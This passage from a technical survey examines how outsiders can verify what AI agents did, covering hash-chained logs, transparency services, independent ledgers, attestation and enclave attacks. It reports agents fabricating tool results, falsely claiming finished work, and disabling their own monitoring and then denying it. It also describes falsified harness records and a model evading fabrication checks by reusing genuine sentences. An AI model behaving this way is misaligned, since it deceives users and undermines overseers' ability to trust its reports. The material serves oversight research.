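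They can detect it together by comparing checkpoints. If two checkpoints cover four entries each but have different roots, the firm has signed two incompatible histories, and it can plausibly disown them only by claiming that somebody else used its key. If the sizes differ, the readers can ask for a consistency proof, which the firm can't produce because the third entries are different. But if the auditor receives only e1 and e2, a consistency proof between that view and the client's will succeed, because the auditor's view is old but not false. The auditor therefore also needs a rule about how recent a checkpoint must be.

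A split view is hard to maintain. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that a reader who requires every new root to extend the previous one can never return to the true log after accepting a false entry. The firm therefore has to keep a separate version of the log for that reader forever, and a single comparison with another reader will expose the split.

Someone has to compare a log's checkpoints to detect tampering. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log isn't tamper-evident if its operator knows that nobody will audit a new entry or checkpoint. Their design assumes at least one incorruptible auditor and some way to pass checkpoints between readers. So a firm's claim that its agent's logs are tamper-evident is incomplete unless the firm also says who receives the checkpoints and how often that party checks them.

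### Public logs of signed statements

The firm can send checkpoints to an existing client, but it can't know in March who will want to rely on the log in November. A public log run by somebody else can serve readers who come later.

The best-known precedent is Certificate Transparency. Certificate authorities issue the certificates that browsers use to recognize websites. If an authority gives a certificate for a bank's domain to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the bank. Laurie and colleagues describe a public log to which anyone can submit a certificate. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to including the certificate within a fixed delay. Browsers can refuse certificates that lack such a timestamp. Monitors download every new entry, check that the entries produce the root that the log's operator signed, and look for certificates that shouldn't exist.

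The system relies on the bank to detect bad certificates in the log, because the bank knows which certificates it requested and has a strong reason to look for others. It may be harder to find someone who can and will check an agent's emails in this way. A client who saw e3 in a public log might not know whether anybody had approved it, and the newspaper that received the email has little reason to check.

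Certificate Transparency also doesn't fully solve the problem of split views, where a dishonest log shows different versions to different readers. Laurie and colleagues note that readers could catch this by sharing the roots they have seen, but they don't define a way to do that, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, extend the idea from certificates to signed statements of any kind. The IETF published this architecture, known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), as a standards-track document in June 2026. An issuer, or somebody acting for it, registers a statement with a "transparency service", which runs the log and takes these steps:

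1. It authenticates whoever is submitting the statement.
2. It verifies the issuer's signature and checks that the statement identifies its issuer and subject.
3. It applies its registration policy, which is itself an entry in the log.
4. It adds the statement to the log.
5. It returns a signed proof that the statement is there.

The architecture calls this proof a "receipt", but "registration proof" is less confusing because the proof is evidence of what a log contains, not of what an agent did.

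If the firm had registered each of the four entries when it was written, it could no longer hide e3 by shortening or rewriting its own copy. An auditor could also repeat the service's checks later, because the service must keep the policy and other information needed for them. But Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers can register some statements and withhold others. They advise relying parties not to accept statements without a registration proof from a service those parties trust. The order of entries in the log may also differ from the order in which the issuer signed them.

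The architecture lets an issuer register the hash of a statement's content, so confidential emails don't have to go into a public log in full. A hash does little to hide something like a price, because anybody can hash likely prices until one matches. Toraman's draft doesn't allow registering only a hash. It requires the service to check the whole record, so a firm that adopts the draft has to show the service every record it registers.

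A registration proof shows that e3 was in the version of the log that the service signed, but the service might have signed a different version for somebody else (a split view). Birkholz and colleagues require a log without forks, yet they make consistency proofs optional. Toraman holds that a registration proof alone doesn't guarantee that relying parties see the same version, and that they also need consistency proofs and somebody who monitors the log. Emirdag writes that the architecture "guarantees" that nobody can show two relying parties different versions of the same chain, but Toraman seems to be right, since Emirdag assumes that the service is honest and concedes that a colluding service and issuer could fabricate or suppress evidence. Registering with two unrelated services would make collusion harder.

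None of this has been used much with agents. Toraman reports that the draft's reference software doesn't yet produce all the fields a transparency service requires, and that no one has published a reproducible demonstration of registering with an outside service.

### Stolen keys and old signatures

A dispute about an agent may begin years after the agent acted, and the firm's signing key may have been stolen by then. Suppose somebody steals the key in June and signs a record, dated 6 March, of an email that the agent never sent. The signature is valid even though the date is false. Under Toraman's draft, a chain can pass every check even if its timestamps run backward, because only the sequence numbers and hashes determine the order. Once the theft is discovered, the honest records from March are in doubt too, because they have the same kind of signature as the forgery.

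A checkpoint from March can separate the genuine records from the forgery. If a client has kept the root from the end of that month, the firm can supply an inclusion proof connecting each genuine record to it, but the thief can't supply one for the forgery. Registration serves the same purpose, since the service records when it added each statement. It also helps after a certificate expires, when software may reject a valid signature. The registration proof shows that the service checked the signature before the certificate expired.

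The date of a checkpoint or a registration shows only that a record existed by then, and the action could have taken place much earlier. Emirdag's draft narrows the gap by having the service reject a record unless the firm's software reports capturing it within 300 seconds of submission. The action must come before the capture, but the draft doesn't limit how long before, so a firm could still submit in November a record of something its agent supposedly did in March.

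If a thief takes the transparency service's key, Birkholz and colleagues suggest rolling the service's log back to a point before the theft and issuing new proofs with a new key. That requires knowing when the theft happened, which may be difficult, and the architecture does not specify how to revoke the old key. Checkpoints that readers saved earlier would at least limit how much history the thief could rewrite.

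Regular key changes limit how long a stolen key is useful. Emirdag requires a new key at least once a year, with an entry in the chain to mark the change. Toraman allows each agent only one key per chain, which exposes an attacker who adds entries in the agent's name with another trusted key. So the firm has to start a new chain whenever it changes keys. An auditor then needs a list of all the chains, or the firm could leave one out.

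Hash functions can also become insecure over time. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* notes that SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995 but that researchers had broken it by 2017, and it expects SHA-256, its successor, to fail eventually. A Certificate Transparency log can't change its hash function, so its operator has to freeze the log and start another. If a firm must keep evidence for longer than it trusts the hash function to remain secure, it can hash the original entries again with a newer function and register the result, as long as it does so before anyone can forge the old hashes.

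### Entries that are false or missing from the start

Checkpoints and registration don't protect against a harness that writes false records, as Dai and colleagues had one do. If the harness writes the outside lawyer's address in e3 instead of press@example.net, the client's checkpoint and the registration proof will both cover the false address. According to Birkholz and colleagues, registering a statement proves only that the issuer produced it. A tamper-evident log may even make the false entry more convincing, because the firm can truthfully tell the auditor that nobody has altered it.

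Now suppose the harness never writes an entry for the press email. The log has three entries, for the other emails, with sequence numbers 0, 1 and 2, so there is no gap where the missing entry would be. Emirdag suggests that a gap would be evidence of suppression even if an attacker controlled the software that captures the agent's actions. That holds if the software numbers a record before somebody suppresses it. But the draft lets either the capture software or the transparency service assign the numbers, and neither would assign one to an email that the software never recorded.

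The cryptography can therefore support the claim that the holder of a particular key committed to the exact bytes of the four-entry log by the date of the checkpoint, and that nobody has changed them since. If the key was safe and somebody compared the checkpoints, the firm can't later revise its account of March. But whether that account was accurate and complete depends on who wrote the entries and what else recorded the same emails.

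## Who has to write the record for an outsider to check it?

After an agent finishes a task, there are usually two accounts of what happened. The model writes a final report for the user, and the harness writes the log. Both come from the audited party, and both can be false.

### Agents that misreport their own work

Researchers described many false final reports by agents in 2026. In one case from *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its query quota and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. GLM 5.3 FlashX, asked to return an Amazon purchase, invented tool outputs and return numbers after its real requests failed. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a travel-booking agent that clicked "Pay" and claimed to see a payment confirmation that its tools had not returned.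 It then created real calendar events from reservation details it had never seen. OpenAI has reported that one of its agents weakened an internal monitoring system and then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Agents can make these reports without intending to deceive. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents reported a tool's failure honestly when their input stated it, but mostly made up results when they had to infer it. Adding one sentence to the prompt reduced the false answers about tenfold.

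Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens when nothing is broken. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, with few enough files for each model to read them all. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though seeing one line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the final report either claimed the review was complete or did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

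False reports are also common in everyday use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of them, and that share grew over time even as episodes became rarer overall. The true number of false reports is probably higher, because developers object only to those they notice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies user complaints, 10.3% of which concerned agents that misstated what they had done. One user discovered only later that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

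Smyth and colleagues could catch the false reports because they had a transcript of every tool call. An auditor with a reliable transcript can do the same, but in an ordinary deployment the harness writes the transcript.

### What a single account can never establish

Zhao proves that some claims stay out of reach for any auditor who has only the audited party's records. The proof uses a simplified model with three assumptions:

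- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge those records.
- When an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder really gave it.

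A "world" is a possible history of the period, including the records it left behind, that fits these assumptions. A rule for reaching verdicts is "sound" if it never returns "supported" when the claim is false or "contradicted" when the claim is true.

Suppose again that an auditor has matched 499 emails in the agent's log to 499 valid grants. The agent may have sent only those emails, or it may also have sent a 500th without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict on the claim that every email had a grant. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the 500th email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable". Zhao's lemma states this generally: if two worlds leave the same records and the claim is true in one and false in the other, the verdict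 must be "undecidable". More skill or time would not help the auditor, because the records are identical.

An independent gateway would log the 500th email if the agent sent it, so the records would no longer be the same whether or not the agent sent it. The auditor would still need the grant log to find out whether anyone had authorized that email.

With both logs, a single action can be enough to contradict a claim. Zhao's proposition covers policies that require a grant for every action. If the records show an action within the claim's scope, and a grant log that is complete for the relevant period has no grant covering it, then "contradicted" is the correct verdict in every world with those records. The action must have happened, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party does not invent actions. Any grant would be in the log, because the log is complete and the audited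 party can't alter it. The press email in the P-7 case contradicts the firm's claim in this way.

"Supported" is much harder to reach, and three corollaries of the lemma explain why.

Under the coverage corollary, a sound rule never returns "supported" if, in every world, the agent could have taken one more action that violates the policy without changing any independent record the auditor reads. For any world in which the claim is true, there is another in which the agent took that extra action and left it out of its log, so the claim is false but the records are the same.

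The authorization corollary applies when a policy requires a person to approve each action and its details. If the independent records do not show such an approval for some action, a sound rule cannot return "supported". For example, only the agent's own interface may have recorded the approval of an email, or the authorization server may have recorded it without the recipient's address. In both cases, the independent records could be the same even if nobody had approved sending that email to that recipient.

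The corollary on completeness extends this to tamper-evident logs. If an unrecorded violation is possible, then signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the audited party's entries cannot justify "supported", because they pass verification whether or not the violation happened.

The corollaries give conditions that are necessary for support but may not be sufficient. For example, an accurate gateway log will still miss any email the agent sends through a private webmail account. Zhao notes that support needs something more, such as a gateway that no action can bypass.

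### If the assumptions are wrong

In practice, gateways and servers sometimes fail. If the mail gateway doesn't log an email, the auditor could return "supported" even though an unapproved email went out. If the authorization server loses a grant, a properly approved email will look like a violation. And if the people who run the server would delete or backdate a grant at the firm's request, the auditor has to treat the server's log as if the firm had written it.

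The audited party may also invent entries, a possibility the model excludes. That means an auditor can't conclude that an email was sent just because the agent's log lists it. A firm has little reason to invent a violation, though a software bug might record one that never happened. The firm has much more reason to invent steps that a policy requires, such as a test run before each release or the removal of names from a document. For these steps, fabrication may be a bigger danger than omission.

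The assumption about approvals could also fail. An agent that controls a browser in which Alvarez is signed in might be able to approve its own request, and the server would record the approval under Alvarez's name.

None of this makes a log with a single writer more useful. The lemma and its corollaries depend on different histories being able to produce the same records, and every additional way for a record to be wrong adds more such histories. Errors in the records weaken only the proposition, which depends on the records being right.

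An auditor who accepts a small risk of error might reasonably trust the log of a harness that almost never drops an entry. But someone would first have to measure how often it drops entries by comparing its logs with another record. Even then, a low rate of accidental omissions would be weak evidence that a firm with something to hide had not left entries out on purpose.

### What a careful reader can find

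A false record might still contain clues, such as a step that makes no sense without another step that is missing. Dai and colleagues tested whether readers notice such clues. They also audited sixteen frameworks and found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the harness. The audit covered only software with public source code, so it left out products such as Claude Code.

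The experiment covered five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks, mostly under Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 84 further runs of three harnesses under GPT-5.5. Three models and a panel of people then read records of the runs. Each reader also received the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes, neither of which the harness had written. The readers had to name the fault the agent was addressing, say whether anyone had altered the record, and quote their evidence.

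A mechanical rule then determined who had written each passage that the models quoted. It counted a passage as corroborated if it was anything other than the agent's own words. This was lenient, because it included tool output that the harness itself had filed. The models also judged for themselves which of their quotations were corroborated, and all three overestimated the share. These are the results for the runs under Claude Sonnet 5:

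| Reader | Named the fault | Overestimate of corroborated evidence | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 18 points | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 55 points | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 46 points | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 79% | not measured | 37% | 10% |

The records were clearly useful, since the models named the fault in at most 17% of runs when given only the final code. But a reader who understands a record can't necessarily tell whether it is true. Claude was the best at telling altered records from clean ones, yet it missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught more, but it also wrongly flagged two in five clean records.

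Dai and colleagues used only alterations so subtle that a strong model, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, could not reliably tell which was altered. Readers might catch a careless forger's changes more often.

In another test, a harness falsified its record while the agent was working. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a false statement that every test had passed. The harness's own hash chain still verified for all 28 records. When the researchers asked Claude whether each record was faithful, it objected to all 14 with the false statement. It objected to 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also to 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek objected to honest records more often than to incomplete ones. Omissions may be harder to detect than additions because they can leave nothing suspicious in the record. When asked only what had happened in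 the run, Claude quoted the false statement as the agent's own report every time.

### A ledger outside the harness

The harness has to call the model and act on a computer, so Dai and colleagues placed a recorder at each point. The first logs every request to the model and every reply. The second logs every process that starts, every file that changes, and the exit code that shows whether a process succeeded or failed. Together they produce a ledger that the harness can't write to.

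Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions:

- The omission check looks in the record for every message in the ledger. If a message is missing, the harness left it out.
- The fabrication check looks in the ledger for every passage in the record. If a passage has no match, the harness invented or rewrote it.

The researchers discovered through the omission check that SWE-agent drops tool calls. Among 365 unaltered records, the two checks found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

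The comparison seems to work better as a job for software than for a reader. When the models received the ledger along with the record, the share of runs in which they named the fault changed by two points or less on the Claude runs, and Claude's own share fell by six points on the GPT-5.5 runs. (The researchers did not ask them to look for alterations with the ledger in hand.)

The two checks caught all 28 falsified runs whose hash chains had verified. In a stricter test on the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers fixed every rule before any of the records existed. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations, and the fabrication check flagged none of the 84 clean records. The omission check flagged 15 of them, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped tool calls in those runs. When the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different task, the fabrication check flagged every one, which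 shows that its rules were not too lax to raise an alarm.

On an earlier set of records from the DeepSeek runs, the checks found 109 of 115 alterations, but the rate of false alarms is less certain. Harnesses legitimately write some text that never reaches the model, so the fabrication check needs a list of exemptions. It flagged 37 of 115 clean records when it used only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, and one after they read the records and added more. Most of the 37 were flagged because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so it has no match in the ledger. The GPT-5.5 test avoided such alarms partly because the researchers already knew the record formats. A firm that sets up the same checks for an unfamiliar harness would probably get many false alarms at first.

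The researchers also had a model try to defeat the checks by slipping one false passage into each of 100 records. The model had the rules and the ledger's entries. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers wrote a stricter version of the check, which caught every attempt in the second 50 but also raised some false alarms on the records of one harness.

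A harness can also give the model false results. In 14 runs, the harness was set to change a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The log of model traffic then contained the false result, and a model that read the ledger was misled. But the other half of the ledger had recorded the test process's exit code, which showed the failure. That record revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change, and it raised no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

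All this takes fairly little storage and time. The ledger has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, although the researchers' version used 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step. The logging added about a millisecond to a typical model call.

### What the ledger misses

The fabrication check can't verify the last tool output of a run or the prompts that the harness writes. In the GPT-5.5 test, it missed only one rewrite, which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a final output. An exit code would expose that change but not most other changes to the text.

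A log of model traffic also shows only what the model wrote, which may be false. If a model falsely reports that it deleted every eligible email thread, and the harness records the report accurately, the ledger and the record will agree. To detect the false report, the auditor needs a record of the deletions. In these experiments, the agents worked on code inside a sandbox for at most seven minutes, so the researchers could log the effects of their actions directly. Email and bank accounts are on a provider's computers, so the provider will usually have the best record of what happened there.

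### Gateways, authorization servers and model providers

Several parties already keep records of what agents do, but each covers only part of an action.

| Second writer | What its record can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | An email went out, to whom and with which attachment | Whether anyone approved it; email sent by another route |
| Authorization server | Somebody approved a grant, and what it covered | Whether the agent acted on it |
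| Model provider | What the harness sent to the model and what came back | Whether a tool call ran, and what it did |
| Service that receives a request | What the agent asked of that service, and the result | What the agent did elsewhere |

A record kept by the model provider has the advantage that the firm running the agent can't edit it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. When they later tested two more harnesses, however, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. They also retrieved the 708 copies within a day, so the test doesn't show how many copies would remain if a dispute began six months later.

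Some providers also make the harness. Anthropic makes Claude Code for its own models, and OpenAI makes Codex. In a dispute over whether the harness malfunctioned, the provider's copy of the record would be independent of the firm that ran the agent, but it would still come from the company that made the harness.

### Receipts from the services an agent calls

The service that receives an agent's request could also sign a statement of what it received. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol for this called Sello. It is meant for an owner who deploys an agent on infrastructure that someone else operates, and who doesn't want to rely on the operator's logs. It works as follows:

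1. The owner's public encryption key goes into the token that authorizes the agent. The token's issuer signs it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The agent presents the token to a service, which checks it and then carries out or refuses the request.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key and signs it with its own.
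4. The service publishes the encrypted receipt in a public log.
5. The owner searches the log for the token's hash, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

The service signs the receipt with a key that neither the agent nor its operator has, so they can't forge one. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking it about 0.28, not counting the time to send it to a public log.

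The protocol assumes that at least one service is honest. A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt, which the owner might catch by looking for receipts from other services that should have been involved. An agent that uses only services that don't issue receipts leaves nothing in the log, so the owner can't tell it from an agent that did nothing. The log's operator could also return ten receipts when there are twenty, and all ten would verify. The receipts can still help prove a violation, but in Zhao's terms they do not provide coverage, because the agent could have taken a further action without changing any of them.

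A receipt contains only hashes of the input and output. If a harness lied about what it sent to a service, the owner could discover that the hash doesn't match the harness's account, but might not be able to find out what the agent really sent.

Sello also protects the owner better than it protects outsiders. If the firm in the March case both owned and operated its agent, only the firm could decrypt the receipts. The client whose documents went to the press would have to rely on the firm to hand over every receipt, including the one for that email.

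No services had adopted the protocol when Figuera described it, and Figuera concedes they have no inherent reason to. The newspaper's mail server, for example, would have to do extra work to help somebody else's client. Large customers could perhaps demand receipts from the services they pay for, but a newspaper would not face that pressure.

### When one firm keeps both records

In Zhao's example, the IT department runs the mail gateway and an identity team runs the authorization server. Both teams belong to the same firm as the agent. This separation may be enough for the firm's own auditors if they know the agent's developers can't tamper with the other two systems. But to the client, the whole firm is the audited party, and a senior manager might have authority over all three teams.

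Whether a writer counts as independent depends partly on who is checking the record. If the client applies Zhao's model with the whole firm as the audited party, none of the three logs is independent, so by the coverage corollary the client can't reach the verdict "supported". The firm's auditors might still reach it from the same logs.

A finding against the firm is more reliable. The firm could have protected itself by deleting the gateway's entry for the press email or adding a grant to cover it. If its logs still show an email without a grant, the client has good reason to believe them, although a grant could have been lost.

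Dai and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their ledger. If the operator can rewrite it and nobody else has a copy, the comparison shows only that two of the operator's records are consistent. The comparison still has some value, because a dishonest firm would have to falsify several systems consistently, perhaps with several people's help. Giving the client regular checkpoints of the gateway's log would also expose later changes to earlier entries. A firm that wants to convince outsiders could have another company run its mail gateway, or let the client's auditor obtain the model provider's copies directly.

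### The privacy cost of a second record

A second record also creates another place from which confidential information can leak. Dai and colleagues' ledger stores everything that passes between the harness and the model, so if an agent reads a patient's file, the ledger will contain the file's text. Storing only hashes of whole messages would expose less, but the checks need to search for passages within longer messages, which they can't do with those hashes.

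Although the receipts are encrypted, anyone who reads Sello's public log can see which service signed each one and which ones belong to the same token. If an agent deals with a clinic or a bankruptcy lawyer, the service's name alone might reveal too much.

Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention, but does not analyze privacy in depth. For the P-7 claim, the gateway might record the sending program, the recipient, the attachment's hash and the time. This record would contain none of the text the agent read or wrote, but it would still show whom the firm writes to.

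Because the record contains so little, it can't be used to answer other questions later. The gateway's four fields and the grant log would be enough to show that the press email violated P-7, but a client who wanted to know what the attachment contained would have to ask the firm for the file.

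## What can hardware attestation establish about the agent that ran?

Neither the gateway's log nor the authorization server's log shows what software wrote the press email. The agent's own entry lists doc-agent/2.4.1, but an altered harness could have written the same version number. To check that the deployed agent is the documented one, a client needs evidence from something the harness doesn't control, and remote attestation gets that evidence from the computer's hardware.

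### How a chip identifies software

A measurement is a hash of a piece of software, usually taken just before the software runs. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that keeps measurements in registers that software can add to but can't overwrite. Before the computer loads a component *c*, the register's value changes from *r* to H(*r* ‖ H(*c*)). This is a hash chain like the one for the four emails, so the final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded.

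In the RATS architecture, Birkholz and colleagues explain that the TPM relies on another component to supply the measurements, starting with code in read-only memory that nothing else has measured. A verifier has to trust the manufacturer's claims about that first layer.

Suppose a client wants to know whether the firm's server is running version 2.4.1. The check has five steps:

1. A verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
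2. The chip signs its register values together with the nonce, using a key that stays inside the chip. This signed statement, called a quote, is the evidence, and the server is the attester.
3. The verifier checks the nonce and confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. For this it relies on an endorsement, a statement in which the manufacturer vouches for the chip.
4. The verifier compares the register values with reference values, which are the ones a server with version 2.4.1 should have.
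5. The verifier signs an attestation result, and the client, as the relying party, decides what to do with it.

The firm probably supplies the reference values if it built the agent. A match then shows that the server loaded the software on the firm's list, but the client still has to find out what that software does.

A TPM records what a computer loaded, but an administrator might change the software in memory afterward. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, makes this much harder. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on services that relay requests to AI models, describes it as a region of the processor that even the operating system can't read or modify. Like a TPM, an enclave can produce a signed measurement, and the software inside can add a few bytes of its own to the signed statement.

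Enclaves differ in how much of a system they protect. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), where a large model usually runs. An ordinary agent can run in a protected virtual machine with few changes, but the client then has to trust everything else in that machine too.

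### Which parts of an agent a measurement covers

Forough and colleagues sketch an agent whose model, local memory, credentials and tool-call checks all sit inside one attested enclave. Document stores and outside services remain beyond it or only partly covered. For a typical agent, the division looks roughly like this:

| Part of the agent | Does the measurement cover it? |
|---|---|
| Firmware, operating system, enclave code | Yes, as the machine loads them |
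| Harness, with its tool definitions and approval settings | Yes, if they belong to the measured software |
| Model weights | Only if somebody has set up the system to measure them |
| Prompts and retrieved text | Usually not, because they arrive later, though a record can hold their hashes |
| Remote tools, such as a mail gateway | No, because they run on other machines |
| The judgment behind an action | No |

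Model weights are often the largest gap. A firm that rents a model over the internet can put its harness in an enclave, but the model runs on the provider's machines, which would need their own attestation. (So would the machines of any other agent that this one delegates to.)

The missing prompts matter just as much for the press email. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that an agent retrieves, and the agent may follow them. If that happened on 6 March, the server was running exactly the measured software the whole time, and every attestation would have succeeded.

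### Known code and good code

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* states that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". A measurement identifies good code only if someone has audited the source and others can rebuild it into a file with the same hash. The 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* adds that a developer who keeps the code secret can prove that something ran correctly, but can't show that it deserves trust through attestation alone.

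*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) offers a partial solution for developers who keep their agents private. The developer puts the agent inside a public wrapper, which passes the agent's inputs and outputs through a guardrail, a filter meant to block harmful content. The enclave measures the wrapper. For each input *x* and response *r*, the wrapper obtains a fresh attestation containing Hash(*x*, *r*), so the user can check that the response went through that guardrail. The user learns nothing about the agent inside, and the guardrail may still have missed harmful content.

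When the harness's source code is open, attestation helps with the problem that the audited party writes its own log. Suppose the client's auditor has read the code and confirmed that it records every tool call. If the harness runs in an enclave, the firm can't replace it undetected with a version that omits some calls, so the log is more trustworthy than one from an ordinary server.

That trust depends on how well the auditor read the code. Unmodified SWE-agent, for example, drops tool calls from its records, and an attestation of it would still verify. An attested harness also doesn't show that the firm had no second copy of the agent running elsewhere. The mail gateway could address this by acting as a relying party itself and refusing email from any machine without a current attestation.

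### The time between the check and the action

Suppose the firm's server starts on Monday 2 March and measures the harness as it loads. On Friday at 14:00, a verifier sends a nonce and gets a quote back at once, and at 14:20 the agent emails the press. The nonce proves that the chip signed the quote after 14:00. But the measurements in the quote are four days old, and if somebody changed the running harness on Wednesday, they may not reflect it. The quote also can't cover anything that happened between 14:00 and 14:20.

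Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that the machine's state can always change immediately after it produces the evidence, so the goal is only to make the evidence recent enough for whoever relies on it. Besides nonces, they describe signed timestamps, which need a trusted clock that the enclave often lacks, and epoch identifiers, which a third party sends out at intervals. An agent could use one identifier for many actions, which would be more practical than waiting for a new challenge before each email.

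Freshness is harder to establish when the relying party checks after the fact. A client who learns of the email in November can't send a challenge to the server as it was in March. The client needs a stored result from someone independent of the firm who was checking the server at the time.

### Binding action records to hardware evidence

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes attaching such a check to every action. The agent's software writes a signed record of each action, its authorization and its outcome. The record also refers to a fresh attestation result for the machine that produced it. Each half answers its own question and receives its own verdict:

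- The action record should show whether somebody had authorized the action and what the outcome was. The verdict is authorized, unauthorized or indeterminate.
- The hardware evidence should show whether the machine was in the state that the operator claims. The verdict is attested, contested (the measurements don't match) or expired (the evidence is stale).

Sokolov is most interested in the combination "authorized, contested", in which the log shows no unauthorized action but the machine was running something else. If the firm's server was genuine, the press email would be "unauthorized, attested", which would rule out the excuse that somebody had replaced the agent.

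Sokolov tested the link between the two halves with a software imitation of a TPM. Its quote included the verifier's nonce and a hash of the action's outcome, and one register held a placeholder for the model's hash. The check returned "attested" for a good quote, "contested" when Sokolov changed the placeholder to simulate a swapped model, and "expired" for a replayed quote. It also rejected a forged outcome presented with a genuine quote. These results show that the protocol can work, but the action record was synthetic, every action was authorized by construction, and the test involved no real hardware or model.

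A TPM signs any hash the software sends it, so a genuine quote can cover a false outcome. Sokolov derives the authorization verdict from the agent's own record and the policy, so the client still needs the authorization server's log to find out whether a person approved the email.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a similar record for a single run of a model, with the model's identity and hashes of its input and output. A verifier still has to appraise the receipt as evidence, so a valid signature on it doesn't mean that the machine passed the appraisal. The first version, *AIR v1* (2026), leaves out receipts for several runs in sequence and receipts that combine separate attestations of a CPU and a GPU. An agent that calls a large model many times would need both.

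### A service that reports each claim separately

Phala runs a gateway that passes requests to AI models in enclaves. The customer gets a signed receipt for each response, with hashes of the request and the response and a link to the attested session (Phala). Instead of a single pass or fail, the session lists separate claims about the CPU's enclave, the platform's security updates, the operating system, the serving software, the GPU and the model weights. Phala's *TCB and Claims* defines three statuses for them:

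- Asserted: evidence backs the claim.
- Refuted: evidence contradicts it.
- Unknown: the verifier did not establish it, and the customer should treat it as not proven.

The claim that the platform's security updates are current is asserted if the evidence is current, refuted if it is stale, and unknown if it is missing. The claim can be refuted even when the overall verification succeeds (Phala), which a single "verified" label would hide. These statuses resemble Zhao's three verdicts, but "unknown" is less definite than "undecidable" because the evidence may exist even if this verifier hasn't seen it.

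If the GPU claim is asserted, the verifier has checked evidence from a genuine Nvidia chip in its protected mode. Phala warns that this doesn't by itself prove which model weights or serving software the provider used. The same chip could run a smaller model than the one the customer paid for. The weights therefore have a separate claim, which may well be unknown while the GPU claim is asserted.

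Each claim also has a source, which can matter more than its status. The strongest source is a verified hardware quote, and the weakest are statements by the model provider or the gateway's operator. For one provider, Privatemode, the enclave claim is marked "asserted" because the gateway relies on a measured intermediary and has not checked the provider's own quote directly. The other common claims are marked "unknown" (Phala). Direct hardware proof is also marked "asserted", so a customer who read only the status could not distinguish it from Privatemode's indirect evidence.

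According to Phala, a passing attestation check establishes that the gateway runs a reviewed release only if the customer enforces an independently obtained list of approved releases. A genuine measurement can also be of insecure software. *Is private inference real yet?*, an independent list of audits, reports that on 5 May 2026, all the models that the RedPill service offered under Phala's name started from development images, and the measured start-up script let the operator log in to the machine. Attestation would have verified that script too, and the audit concludes that no customer check could fix the problem.

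### Attacks on enclaves

All of this assumes that the hardware works as the manufacturer says, but researchers have repeatedly found cases where it doesn't. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a small, cheap device inside a server to interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD hardware. On Intel's TDX, they could also forge attestation reports. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that can also produce valid attestation reports.

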